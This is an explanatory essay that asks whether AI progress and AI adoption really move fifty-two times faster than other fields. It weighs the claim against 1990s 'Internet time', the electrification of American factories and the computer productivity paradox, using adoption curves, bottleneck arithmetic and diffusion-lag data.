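# Whether one week in AI equals one year elsewhere: the speed of AI progress and of its adoption in other fields

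## The claim and the terms needed to test it

People who build, sell or write about artificial intelligence (AI) often say that one week in their field equals one year in any other. In the 1990s, the computer industry expressed much the same idea with the phrase "Internet time". People who make the claim today mostly mean generative AI, systems that learn from very large collections of text, images and computer code and produce new text, images or code on request. The American company OpenAI made such systems familiar to the public with ChatGPT, a conversational program it released in November 2022. Since then, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others have competed to release stronger models, the trained programs at the core of these products.

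A technology can improve, spread and raise output at different speeds. An engine may get better every year while factories take decades to install it, and a factory that has installed it may still produce no more than before. Testing whether one week in AI equals one year elsewhere requires choosing which speed to measure, in what unit, and against which other field.

### The saying and its variants

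The claim is usually attributed to Rob Thomas, IBM's senior vice president for software and chief commercial officer, who in 2024 spoke of an "AI year" that lasts a week. His exact words are hard to establish. He probably said it at a live podcast recording with the writer Malcolm Gladwell during New York Tech Week, but IBM's page for that episode, *AI and the productivity paradox*, has a short summary and no transcript. The wording in circulation comes from second-hand reports. One of them, the undated *IBM VP Rob Thomas* in the Times of AI, first applies the claim to the development of AI itself, where a week now brings what used to take a year. A few lines later it moves on to healthcare, finance and manufacturing, but gives no figure for any of them.

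Thomas has used longer timescales elsewhere. On an earlier episode of the same podcast, he told Gladwell that things would "be different a year from now" (IBM, 2021). In *AI is pervasive. Here's when we'll see its real economic benefits materialize*, Thomas (2024) expected widespread economic benefits to begin within three years, and Thomas (2025) put AI only at its light-bulb stage, an early point in the history of electricity. It is consistent to measure changes in AI models in weeks and changes in the economy in years, as long as the two are kept separate.

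Variants of the claim do not always separate the speed of AI progress from the speed of its adoption. *The New Speed of Business*, a short video from the Wall Street Journal's Leadership Institute, has a subtitle about AI adoption moving in "dog years". The Australian (2026) carried it on 11 February. The video features Leigh-Ann Russell, chief information officer of the bank BNY, and Stephen Carvelli, chief technology officer of the car retailer Sonic Automotive, but the phrase may be the editors' own. By the popular rule, a dog ages seven years in one, so this variant lowers the ratio from fifty-two to seven and is about how fast companies adopt AI, not how fast AI improves.

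Lance Ulanoff's 2025 TechRadar column, *We're all on AI time now*, conflates the speed of AI progress with the speed of its adoption. Ulanoff asserts, without a source, that model capabilities double every three months, while the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years. On adoption, he says ChatGPT took two years to reach 365 billion searches a year and Google took nine. Even these figures give ratios of only 8 and 4.5, well short of the 52 implied by equating a week with a year.

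In September 2026 the Indian business daily Mint opened an article with "A week is a long time in the world of AI." Anthropic had launched its model Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra two days later. By 6 September Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had declared that artificial general intelligence had arrived, while OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was urging "extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns". The article noted that Huang, the loudest of those calling such releases historic, sells the chips that the models run on.

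Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a former IBM executive who writes about technology, contrasts AI time with "enterprise time". He cites The Economist, which found that executives at 44% of S&P 500 companies had discussed AI on earnings calls in the first quarter of 2025, but that AI was changing business much more slowly than expected.

### Four readings

For people who follow the news, the saying describes how often new models come out. Releases are certainly frequent, and the newsletter *Last Week in AI #345* (2026) listed five new models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late September 2026. But the number of releases is a poor measure of progress. One of the five, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, cost 40% less than Opus 5 and matched the existing Fable 5.1 on most work. In October, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon two weeks after its previous model, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *AI #192*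 that nobody could use it yet.

The saying may instead refer to how fast the tools get better. This is measured by the improvement rate, the percentage by which a technology's performance, or its performance per unit of cost, rises in a year. If a new model does the same work as an old one for 40% less money, performance per dollar rises by two thirds, because the same budget buys 1/0.6 = 1.67 times as much. For quantities that grow very fast, people usually give the doubling time, which is how long the quantity takes to double. A doubling time of two years is an improvement rate of 41% a year, and a doubling time of three months means a sixteenfold rise in a year.

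The speed at which AI tools improve is separate from the speed at which they change people's work, if they change it at all. Srijan A, a software developer in Bengaluru, told Mint that he used to plan with some confidence on five engineers for six months, but that two model releases later, one or two people might do the same job. A week of AI progress made much less difference to two other people in the article. Shagun Ohri, who founded and runs an AI company, asks only which capability each release materially improved and whether that helps the company's work. Aakrit Vaish, who invests in AI companies, cares more about whether a founder who wants to detect bank fraud has ever worked in a bank.

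Outsiders care most about how fast a field's results improve, measured in the field's own units, such as patients cured, frauds stopped or forecast accuracy. New models can come out rapidly without improving those results. Suppose a bank installs every new model the week it comes out, and each one flags more suspicious payments than the last. The bank must phone the customer before it blocks a payment, and its staff can make only 200 calls a day. If the models were already flagging more than 200 payments a day, five releases in a month would not increase the number of frauds stopped.

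Something like this may be happening widely. The Week's *Is AI really enabling productivity gains?*, from February 2026, reports a survey of 6,000 executives by the US National Bureau of Economic Research. Some 69% of businesses used AI, yet more than 80% of the executives saw no effect on either employment or productivity. Their impressions are weak evidence, because productivity is hard to measure even with good data and managers can miss a small but real effect, but gains as large as a year's progress every week would be hard to miss.

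### Capability, diffusion and the adoption curve

Capability is what an AI system can do under test conditions, whether or not anyone uses it. Diffusion is the spread of a technology among people, firms and countries, and into the way they work.

A common measure of AI capability is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known series of these measurements. In November 2026, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* objected that such tests favour tidy tasks because a machine has to be able to mark the answers right or wrong. Data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI pointed to much shorter tasks. OpenAI's internal figure, which uses an 80% success rate, also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026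 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This evidence comes from only two companies, both of which build AI. Ordinary firms have less expertise and probably lag further behind the tests.

Measuring diffusion takes at least two numbers. The adoption rate is the share of people or firms that use a technology at all, and the intensity of use is how much the adopters use it, for example the share of their working hours spent using it. The two can differ greatly. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) cites a Stanford University report in which 88% of the organisations surveyed used AI in at least one business function in 2025, and a Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis estimate that generative AI accounted for 5.7% of total working hours by August of that year. The two figures come from different populations, so their exact ratio means little. Still,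 a firm where one marketing assistant drafts emails with AI counts towards the 88% just as much as a firm that has rebuilt its operations.

The adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a given country, firm or field. It often ends long before the technology has much effect. In the column on AI time, Ulanoff recalls first seeing digital publishing tools in the mid-1970s and many people in the trade switching to them only in the middle or late 1980s. The lag was presumably over by the time he saw them, so the decade that followed was diffusion.

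Diffusion usually traces an S-shaped curve. Few people adopt at first, then many do in quick succession, and then growth tails off because hardly anyone is left to convert. The standard formula is

share of adopters at time t = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where K is the ceiling, t₀ is the moment when half of the eventual adopters have adopted, and r sets the speed. The climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes about 4.4/r years, so with r = 0.5 per year it takes almost nine. On that curve the number of adopters grows by roughly 65% a year near the beginning, but by only 24% in the year after the midpoint and by next to nothing near the end. Anyone who extends the early growth rate in a straight line will therefore forecast too much. The same arithmetic explains why the adoption rate of AI among organisations has little more to tell: a figure of 88% cannot double, whereas 5.7% of working hours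 can double four times.

The curve stretches out mostly because a technology needs complementary investment, meaning spending on skills, data, reorganisation and equipment, before it pays off. Mint's *Here's how long it will take for AI to reach its potential* (2026) describes AI in large companies as "everywhere and nowhere at once". Employees use it to summarise meetings and draft emails, but their jobs have not fundamentally changed, except mainly in software development. The same article, as carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima, explains that AI needs the right data, permissions, guardrails and human roles around it, and that each company usually has to build these from scratch. Executives also work to five-year planning cycles and are still writing off systems they bought three years ago, and the release of a better model does not speed up any of these steps.

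To guess how long something will take, forecasters start with a base rate, which is how often or how fast similar things happened in the past. They then adjust it for whatever is different this time.

### Equivalent years

Comparing fields requires a common unit, because a better weather forecast can't be compared directly with a faster chip. One such unit is the equivalent year, which is the amount a field used to gain in a year, measured in the field's own unit. If the error on some measurement used to fall by two points a year and falls by six points this year, the field has made three equivalent years of progress in one calendar year.

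Willison (2024), a software developer's blog, reports a calculation of this kind by Matt Webb. Generative AI had cut a piece of development work from four days to 20 minutes, which Webb equated to about ten years of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The figure is right if a day has eight working hours and a doubling takes 18 months: 1,920 minutes is 96 times 20, 96 is about 6.6 doublings, and 6.6 times 1.5 years is 9.9. With a doubling every two years, the same saving equals 13 years. The result therefore depends substantially on the past rate of progress used for comparison, and any advance in a field that had been standing still would give an absurdly large number. Webb's figure also covers only a single task, not a whole field.

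In these units, the saying means that AI makes 52 equivalent years of progress every calendar year. How plausible that is depends on the comparison field. If the field improves by 1% a year, AI would have to become about 1.7 times better each year, which is quite believable. If the field improves by 10% a year, AI would have to become 142 times better. If the comparison is with chips that double in performance every two years, AI would need 26 doublings a year, a factor of 67 million.

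### The bottleneck formula

A field produces its results in many steps, and AI may speed up only some of them. A bottleneck is a step that AI does not speed up and that therefore limits the speed of the whole process, as the telephone calls did in the bank. In computer engineering, Amdahl's law is the formula for this limit.

Let the whole job take one unit of time. A share s of that time goes on steps that AI makes f times faster, so those steps now take s/f. The remaining steps still take 1 − s. Dividing the old time by the new gives

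speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/f)

With s = 0.6 and f = 10, the job takes 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46 of its original time, so it goes about 2.2 times faster. As f rises without limit, s/f approaches zero but the 0.4 stays, so the speed-up never exceeds 1/0.4 = 2.5.

We can use the formula to calculate how much of a job AI would have to take over to fit a year's work into a week. Even if AI did its share instantly, that share would have to account for 98.1% of the original time. If AI were a hundred times faster instead, the share would have to be 99.1%. *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”*, an excerpt from the book *Obsolete*, makes the general point that 99.9% automation can be vastly different from 100%. If AI takes over work that accounts for 99.9% of the original time, the remaining 0.1% limits the speedup to a thousand times, however good the AI is, and only full automation removes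 that limit.

The formula assumes that the steps follow one another and that the job stays the same. People may instead run steps in parallel or drop some of them, which raises the speed-up, or AI may create new work, such as checking its output, which lowers it. Because s is a share of time, AI could handle nine tasks out of ten and still leave most of the working day unchanged if the tenth task takes up most of the day.

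### Two meanings of "compound"

Enthusiasts often add that progress in AI compounds, a word with two easily confused meanings. One is that capability doubles repeatedly, so each doubling adds twice as much as the one before. This can happen simply because developers keep multiplying their inputs. The introductory guide by AISafety.info lists spending on training among the drivers of progress and puts its growth at 2.6-fold a year, or nearly 18-fold in three years.

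In the other meaning, gains in a field make that field's next gains easier, so growth doesn't require ever larger input from outside. Better machine tools, for instance, let engineers build even better ones.

Repeated doublings of AI's capability do not produce self-feeding growth in the fields that use it. One reason is the bottleneck, the work that AI does not speed up. If s stays at 0.6 and AI's speed at its share of the work doubles three times, from 10 to 20, 40 and 80, the speed-up of the whole job rises from 2.17 to 2.33, 2.41 and 2.45. An eightfold improvement in the tool makes the job 13% faster, and each doubling adds less than the one before. The other reason is that many results do not feed back into the work that produced them. Stopping a fraud today does not make a bank better at telephoning customers tomorrow, and the fraudsters may well adapt.

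Progress in a field could itself compound if AI sped up a growing share of the work as it became more capable, and if the field's products were also its tools. AI development is the obvious candidate, because a model that writes good code can help build its successor. But developers still need to run experiments to test the successor, and faster programming can only partly reduce the computing time these take.

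## "Internet time": the same claim in the 1990s

"Internet time" was the belief, common between about 1995 and 2000, that one year on the Internet brought as much change as seven years elsewhere. It is the closest precedent for the claim about AI. Companies invested a great deal of money based on it, and enough time has passed to see how their plans turned out.

Nobody seems to know who said it first. In *origins of "an internet year is like a dog year"*, the sociologist Barry Wellman (2009) asked a mailing list of Internet researchers where the saying came from because a journal editor wanted a citation. The only academic source anyone offered was one of Wellman's own articles. One reply mentioned a version in which three months on the Internet equal a normal year. A contributor to *off-topic*, a discussion among network engineers, remembered the same four-to-one ratio from Britain, where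 people joked that a five-year plan would last little more than a year. Jim Clark, a founder of the browser company Netscape, called it "Netscape time".

A 1997 conference slide, *What is "Internet Time"?*, defines the phrase as a catchy term for the ever faster release of new products and adds that on Internet time, protocols become standards "overnight". The business plans of the period depended on both frequent releases and fast adoption, but companies control only how often they release products.

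### The business case

In *The myth of Internet time*, written shortly after technology shares crashed, Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T's research laboratories, thought that the idea that seven years of ordinary product cycles now took one had misled investors more than any other. On this reasoning, a new market would settle almost at once, and network effects, which make a service more valuable the more people use it, would then lock customers in to whichever company arrived first. Investors therefore believed that it made sense to pay almost any price to be first, and that there was no time to check whether the business could make money.

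In the spring of 1999, more than two dozen venture capitalists spent eight weeks competing to fund seven "pet portals", websites each meant to be the entry point for everything related to pets. According to Odlyzko's *Implications for the Long Distance Network*, the online grocer Webvan assumed it had to build a giant distribution network within a year or two or lose the market to a competitor. Demand grew slowly and Webvan went bankrupt. Its last chief executive admitted, "We made the assumption that capital was endless, and demand was endless."

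### What did speed up

Software companies did get faster. Michael Cusumano of MIT and David Yoffie of Harvard Business School interviewed more than 40 managers and engineers at Netscape and Microsoft for their book *Competing on Internet Time* (1998). Older projects had produced a complete specification, then a detailed design, then the separate parts, and finally combined and tested the parts in one long round. Netscape and Microsoft started coding from a rough statement of goals, kept changing the specification until late in the project, and combined everybody's code into a working program every day.

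Combining the code had been a bottleneck. Lloyd Tabb, who ran Netscape's tools for this, told Cusumano and Yoffie that a team that needs a week to integrate its work has a cycle time of a week, and that Netscape's took hours. The company could release a new test version about every six weeks. Because customers downloaded it, Netscape saved the two months or more that other firms spent packaging and shipping disks.

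The gains had limits. Netscape skimped on testing, and planning a new server product could still take nine months. *Internet Time as History* (Kim, 1999), a review of the book, reports its conclusion that Netscape's methods differed little from those of firms under less time pressure. Netscape held about 90% of the browser market in 1996, but despite its speed it then lost its lead to Microsoft, which gave its own browser away to everyone.

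### Odlyzko's decade rule

Odlyzko accepted that product cycles had become shorter, for cars as well as software, but he objected that consumers were not adopting new products any faster. He allowed one exception, the browser. The test version of Mosaic, the first popular browser, came out in early 1993, and web traffic dominated the Internet by the end of 1994.

He contrasted this with technologies and businesses that were spreading slowly. HTTP 1.1, an improved set of rules for exchanging web pages, was "slowly moving towards dominance" half a dozen years after work on it began. IPv6, a new addressing system meant to replace one that was running out of addresses, was about as old and still rare. In 1995 people had predicted that Internet telephony would soon put the phone companies out of business, but it was still barely noticeable. Amazon, the dominant online bookseller, had less than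 10% of US book sales after six years in business, and eBay had taken little of the classified advertising that newspapers depended on.

Napster, a music-sharing program, was the hardest case for him. Within 18 months of its release, it accounted for about a quarter of Internet traffic at several universities. He replied that students were not the general public, and that sales of recorded music had reached a new high in 2000.

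From such cases and a study he published in 1997, Odlyzko concluded that even a compelling new product generally takes about a decade to win wide acceptance. Music CDs and mobile phones each took longer. He found the same idea in a maxim that the computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider quoted in 1965, that people overestimate what can happen in one year and underestimate what can happen in five or ten. Because customers were not leaving at Internet speed, established firms had time to adapt.

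The rule is imprecise because it sets no threshold for "wide acceptance" and no date from which to start counting. Odlyzko wrote that colour television took about a decade to reach 75% of American households. That is true if one counts from the mid-1960s, when sales took off, but the first sets went on sale in 1954. Mobile phones had about 200,000 US subscribers in 1985, 28 million in 1995 and 97 million in 2000, so after 15 years roughly 60% of Americans still had no mobile phone. "A decade or two" would fit his examples better. The examples also come only from the United States, a rich country, and adoption often took longer elsewhere.

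### The traffic figure

The main statistical support for Internet time was an estimate that traffic, the amount of data crossing the network, doubled every 100 days, or grew about 12.5-fold a year. A 1997 paper by the search company Inktomi attributed the estimate to UUNet, one of the largest network operators. *The Emerging Digital Economy* (1998), a US Department of Commerce report by Margherio, Henry and colleagues, repeated it.

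*Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) compiles the available data on traffic over the main long-distance links in the United States. Those links carried 1 terabyte a month at the end of 1990, 16.3 at the end of 1994, about 1,500 at the end of 1996, and between 20,000 and 35,000 at the end of 2000. So traffic doubled about once a year until 1994, every 3.7 months during 1995 and 1996, and every 11 to 13 months after that. The figures up to 1994 are precise because the government funded the main network and measured it. The later ones are estimates, and the consultancy RHK thought that traffic was tripling each year, which is still far below a twelvefold rise.

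Simple arithmetic could have shown that Internet traffic was not doubling every three months. If it had done so from 1994 to 2000, it would have grown 17-million-fold, and each of America's 150 million Internet users would have been receiving 5 million bits per second around the clock, though most had modems limited to 28,000 bits per second.

By October 1998, Coffman and Odlyzko's *The size and growth rate of the Internet* had corrected the growth rate to about 100% a year, but people kept repeating the old figure. In the autumn of 2000, James Crowe, head of the network company Level 3, cited it to financial analysts as proof that the supply of optical fibre could not meet demand, according to Odlyzko's *Internet growth*. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, wrote in a book that year that data traffic had doubled every 90 days in 1999. Odlyzko's slides,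 *Internet traffic growth*, list a Business Week article from October 2000 as another example.

Part of the problem was what the figure measured. According to Dreazen's Wall Street Journal report, *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, people familiar with UUNet said the company routinely counted cable capacity as traffic. Its parent, WorldCom, conceded that traffic had rarely if ever doubled every 100 days, but insisted that the figure had described the capacity of its own network and denied any intent to mislead.

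Many engineers knew that Internet traffic was growing more slowly than claimed, but kept quiet. Odlyzko asked them why in 2010. Some said they had not wanted to criticise a colleague in front of outsiders, and others had found the myth useful when arguing for bigger budgets. He remembered a meeting at AT&T's Internet division, which had been telling customers that traffic grew tenfold a year. The division's traffic was growing fourfold a year and the whole Internet's twofold, so its market share was doubling. Many at the meeting were disappointed to hear this, partly because the belief that they were losing share had been a good argument for more resources.

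More than a dozen companies had built expensive networks by then. Dreazen reports that only 2.7% of the fibre in the United States was in use, that the price of capacity had fallen by an average of 65% a year over the previous two years, and that most of the long-distance data carriers had filed for bankruptcy.

Even the true growth rate of data traffic was high compared with that of phone calls. Coffman and Odlyzko report that the number of US phone calls grew 5.6% a year over the twentieth century, and that long-distance calls grew 12% a year from 1930 to 2000. At those rates, one doubling takes nearly 13 years for all calls and about six years for long-distance calls. The seven-to-one ratio was therefore about right for data traffic compared with long-distance calls, but it was a mistake to apply it to selling pet food and groceries.

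### Where the clock starts

The other famous statistic of the time compared the Internet with older media. Margherio and colleagues wrote that radio took 38 years to reach 50 million people, television 13 and the Internet four. Gisle Hannemyr, in *The Internet as Hyperbole*, found several hundred repetitions of these figures, attributed to more than a dozen people. He traced them to a 1997 graph by the investment bank Morgan Stanley. The figures passed from the Commerce Department into a report for the European Commission, a newspaper supplement and finally a scholarly book, which presented the American numbers as worldwide ones.

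Hannemyr counted the users again from census tables and industry records. Morgan Stanley's graph shows about 50 million radio listeners in 1960, or 28% of the American population, when, by his estimate, 149 million people lived in homes with a radio. The graph also starts its count of Internet users at almost zero in about 1994, when more than 6 million Americans were already using the Internet.

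Even with the count corrected, the comparison depends on the starting year chosen for each medium. The Commerce report counted the Internet from 1993, when the Mosaic browser appeared, but counted radio from the early 1920s rather than from a comparable improvement in radio sets. For a fairer comparison, Hannemyr looked for the year in which each medium settled into its lasting form as a public service. He chose 1920 for radio, when the first public station opened; 1945 for television, when the end of the war let manufacturers start producing sets; and 1989 for the Internet, when companies began selling access to it. The table lists these dates and others he considered and rejected. The years in which each medium reached 50 million Americans are interpolated from his counts at five-year intervals.

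| Medium | Reached 50 million | Starting point | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | about 1929 | 1894, wireless telegraph demonstrated | 35 |
| | | 1920, first public station | 9 |
| Television | about 1953 | 1911, first patent | 42 |
| | | 1945, commercial production of sets | 8 |
| Internet | about 1998 | 1969, its forerunner, the ARPANET | 29 |
| | | 1989, first commercial access | 9 |
| | | 1993, Mosaic | 5 |

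The Internet spread seven times as fast as radio if radio is dated from 1894 and the Internet from 1993, but only a third as fast if they are dated from 1920 and 1969. On Hannemyr's dates, the two took about the same time, but the Internet reached a smaller share of the population, which had more than doubled since 1930.

His choice of 1989 is disputable because few people outside universities had any reason to go online before the web existed. But even counting from Mosaic, the Internet spread less than twice as fast as radio. His method also favours the Internet by counting everyone in a connected household as a user. A child or grandparent was more likely to listen to the family radio than to use the family modem.

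Starting the clock late also leaves out earlier technologies that made fast adoption possible. *Dangerous S-Curves Ahead!*, an essay by a historian of computing, compares the iPod with the phonograph. Consumers adopted the iPod far more quickly, but only after the phonograph had accustomed them to recorded music and the Walkman to carrying it around. The Internet also ran over existing telephone lines, and in 1994 and 1995 online services such as CompuServe and America Online connected about 8 million existing subscribers to it. Timing ChatGPT's adoption from its release likewise leaves out the web, the smartphone and the search box, which had already made it easier to adopt.

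### The defence, and the next twenty years

Internet time still had defenders after the crash. ClickZ's *This Week's Agenda*, a column for online advertisers from the early 2000s, argued that change had moved elsewhere rather than slowed. It predicted that wireless connections would improve as fast as computer chips, because radios contain them, and that broadband would soon be available everywhere without new cables. The column was right about the technology but gave no reason to think that people would adopt it equally fast. Most American adults did not own a smartphone until about 2013.

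Odlyzko still expected the Internet to change everything, as the telegraph and electricity had, and he warned against swinging from worship to cynicism. In a later talk, *High-tech bubbles, technology diffusion, and how to prepare for the next techno-mania*, he added a second exception to his rule, "forcing agents", by which he evidently meant organisations powerful enough to impose a technology on others.

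Most of his slow examples did eventually transform their industries. By common estimates, Amazon was selling around half of the printed books bought in the United States by about 2020, and the bookshop chain Borders had gone bankrupt in 2011. American newspapers' revenue from classified advertising fell from nearly $20 billion in 2000 to less than $5 billion in 2012, although Craigslist and specialist sites for jobs, cars and houses caused more of the decline than eBay. Internet calls became common after Skype appeared in 2003, but most American homes had given up their landlines by 2017 mainly for mobile phones. A court ruling led Napster to shut down in 2001, but file sharing, and then digital sales and streaming, still transformed the music industry, and by the mid-2010s US revenue from recorded music was less than half its 1999 level.

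Some of the failed business ideas also worked later for other companies. Chewy, which sells pet supplies online, started in 2011 and had sales of about $7 billion in 2020. The pandemic made grocery delivery an everyday service that same year. The first movers of 1999 were right about what people would eventually buy, but they went bankrupt before there was enough demand.

The technical standards spread at different speeds. HTTP 1.1 became the normal way to deliver web pages during the 2000s, roughly on Odlyzko's schedule. IPv6, first specified in 1995, was reaching only about a third of Google's users in 2021. It required network operators everywhere to change their equipment, and they had found it cheaper to make the old addresses last by letting many devices share one.

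Odlyzko himself predicted that video would reach people over the Internet mainly as files to store and play later, not as a live stream. He expected the Internet and television to take about a decade to converge. He was about right on the timing but wrong about how video would be delivered. Netflix began streaming in 2007, and by 2011 it accounted for about a third of evening download traffic in North America.

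## How long earlier technologies took to spread

Odlyzko's rule that a good new product takes about a decade to become widely accepted is based mostly on consumer products. Firms often need longer, because a new machine may be worth little to them until they change how they work. Economic historians have studied this delay closely in American factories, which took more than forty years to switch from steam engines to electric motors.

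### Electric motors in American factories

Thomas Edison began selling electricity in 1882, and American manufacturers probably first used it to drive machinery a year later. By 1899, according to Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors made up less than 5% of the capacity that drove factory machines. Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach 50%.

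In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) puts electricity's share of the power driving factory machinery at 25% in 1909 and about 78% in 1929. These figures roughly follow an S-curve with a ceiling of 100% and a growth rate r of 0.14 per year, which takes just over 30 years to climb from 10% to 90%.

Before electricity, one steam engine or water wheel usually drove a whole factory. It turned long line shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor, and leather belts connected them to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whatever order the work required. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were running, and when a shaft broke, every machine in the room stopped.

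Early adopters of electricity replaced only their steam engines. The owners of the Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, brought in electricity from a dam upriver and put motors in the basement, near the old steam engines. One motor turned the shafts for 1,200 looms. The looms, belts and shafts stayed where they were, and the mill worked the same way as before.

From the 1890s, some manufacturers split their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's works at Schenectady had 43 such motors. Shorter shafts and the ability to switch off idle groups typically cut coal consumption by 20 to 25%. But fuel made up only 0.5% to 3% of the cost of the finished goods, so this lowered total costs by less than 1%.

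The large gains came from unit drive, in which every machine has its own motor. Together, these motors needed five to seven times the capacity of one motor shared by the same machines. But owners could now arrange the machines in the order of the work, move them when the work changed, and run cranes through the space the shafts had occupied. Roofs no longer had to carry heavy shafting, so buildings could be lighter and cheaper.

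In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports that, after a switch to electric drive, output had often risen by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These reports came from early enthusiasts, and owners who were disappointed with their conversions were presumably less likely to speak at engineering meetings. Still, the superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power as the shafts.

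### The gains of the 1920s

Engineers therefore knew how to get the gains by about 1901, but national statistics did not show them for almost another twenty years. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, track total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined. In American manufacturing it grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, and then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Each year of the 1920s therefore brought at least as much progress as five years at the earlier rate. That was exceptionally fast for a whole sector, but only about a tenth of the 52-fold ratio that the saying about AI implies. It also came after owners had been installing motors for more than thirty years.

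Factory owners waited mainly because getting the full benefit of unit drive meant abandoning usable buildings and equipment, which did not pay for most of them. Electricity also remained expensive until about 1914 to 1917, when large regional power stations lowered its real price. Then the investment boom of the 1920s gave firms the chance to build new single-storey plants around the flow of materials. Some owners never converted. A former employee told Devine that a shoe factory in Maine used line shafts until 1962.

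The surge had causes besides electricity. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial workers' hourly wages, adjusted for inflation, were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. Employers therefore had strong reasons to save labour and keep experienced staff. Assembly lines and automatic handling of materials were also spreading.

David and Wright argue that these developments reinforced one another, and they offer two pieces of evidence that electricity mattered. Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 groups of industries, which is easier to explain by a common cause than by many unrelated inventions. Industries that electrified more also had larger gains in output per unit of capital, although this correlation cannot separate the effect of the motors from that of the new buildings that housed them.

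### Computers and the productivity J-curve

David wrote about motors to explain the Solow paradox, which is named after a remark about computers by the economist Robert Solow. In July 1987 Solow wrote in the New York Review of Books: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." David replied that an observer in 1900 could have said the same about dynamos, the machines that generate electricity.

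Productivity figures supported Solow when he wrote. Output per hour in American business grew by almost 3% a year from the late 1940s to 1973, but by only about 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995. It then grew by about 3% a year until 2004, roughly a quarter of a century after firms began buying microcomputers. Part of the faster growth came from the computer industry and part from heavy users of computers, such as retailers and wholesalers. American supermarkets had begun scanning barcodes in 1974, but the larger gains came when chains such as Walmart used the sales data to reorganise their warehouses and deliveries.

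The comparison with electricity is not exact. In 1994 the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel offered a simpler explanation of the paradox: computers made up only about 2% of the stock of business equipment and buildings, too little to raise national growth by much, however useful each one was. The surge also faded after 2004, when productivity growth fell back to about 1.5% a year, whereas the high growth that began with factory electrification lasted, with interruptions, into the 1970s.

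*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, added an explanation based on how productivity is measured. A technology with many uses requires a great deal of complementary investment, much of it in intangible assets such as new procedures, staff skills and business models, which national accounts mostly leave out. In the early years, firms use labour and capital to build assets that are not counted as output, so measured productivity looks worse than it is. Later, those assets help produce goods that are counted, but the assets are still not counted as an input, so measured productivity growth looks better than it is. Plotted over time, the error dips and then rises in a J shape.

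Suppose a firm has 100 employees who together make 100 units a year. It assigns ten of them to redesign its work around a new system, and output falls to 90. Statisticians record a 10% drop in productivity, although the ten employees have built something valuable. When the redesign is finished, the 100 employees together make 120 units a year. Output per employee appears to have risen by a third, but the firm's real improvement over its starting point is at most 20%, and part of that is the return on the year of redesign.

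Brynjolfsson and his colleagues calculated that US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 would be 15.9% above the official figure if the hidden investment connected with computer hardware and software were counted. This is a large correction to the level of productivity, but even if the whole gap had opened within twenty years, it would have added only about 0.7 percentage points to annual productivity growth.

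People can also use the J-curve to excuse any technology that disappoints, because measured productivity stays flat both when firms are building hidden assets, such as new procedures and skills, and when the technology is of little use. To tell these cases apart, economists have to look at what firms are doing. How shareholders value firms may help, since they have a reason to count these assets, which national accounts ignore.

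### How to date a technology's arrival

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied the spread of 15 technologies, including steamships, railways, telephones, electricity, cars and the Internet, across 166 countries. They found that countries adopted a technology on average 45 years after its invention.

No archive records when each technology first came into use in every country, so Comin and Hobijn estimated the dates from later data on use, such as the tonnage of steamships or the number of cars. Use grows fastest just after a technology arrives and more slowly as the years pass. So if use is still growing very fast in one country and has settled to a steady pace in another, the technology probably reached the first country more recently.

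In a simplified form, their equation is

log of use in year t = a + b·t + c·ln(t − T) + an allowance for the country's income

where T is the year of arrival and a measures how heavily the country uses the technology. The numbers b and c describe the shape of the curve, which Comin and Hobijn assumed to be the same everywhere and estimated from American data. The term c·ln(t − T) grows by about c/(t − T) each year, so it adds c/5 five years after arrival and only c/50 fifty years after. This makes the bend in the curve a kind of clock. For each country, they looked for the value of T that fitted the data best, and the adoption lag is T minus the year of invention.

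Comin and Hobijn (2008), an earlier version with the same title, gives merchant steamships as an example. An American inventor patented a steamboat design in 1788. The curves imply that steamships arrived in the United States in 1813 (25 years later), in Argentina in 1868 (80 years), in Japan in 1901 (113 years) and in Nigeria in 1959 (171 years).

These dates are estimates from an equation, not records of the first ship. The Japanese company Mitsubishi was running steamers to Shanghai in 1875, a quarter of a century before the estimated arrival. The equation also fits Japan very badly because the Second World War destroyed most of its merchant fleet, which the curve cannot account for. Comin and Hobijn discarded about 30% of all the estimates in the 2008 version as impossible because they placed a technology's adoption more than ten years before its invention. The average lag is therefore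 better evidence than the figure for any one country.

### The fall in adoption lags

Countries adopted newer technologies sooner after their invention. In the 2008 version, the average lag fell by 4.3 years for each decade later that a technology was invented. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so the acceleration began long before computers. If the trend continued in a straight line, the lag would reach zero for technologies invented early in this century. The almost immediate spread of ChatGPT therefore continues an old trend.

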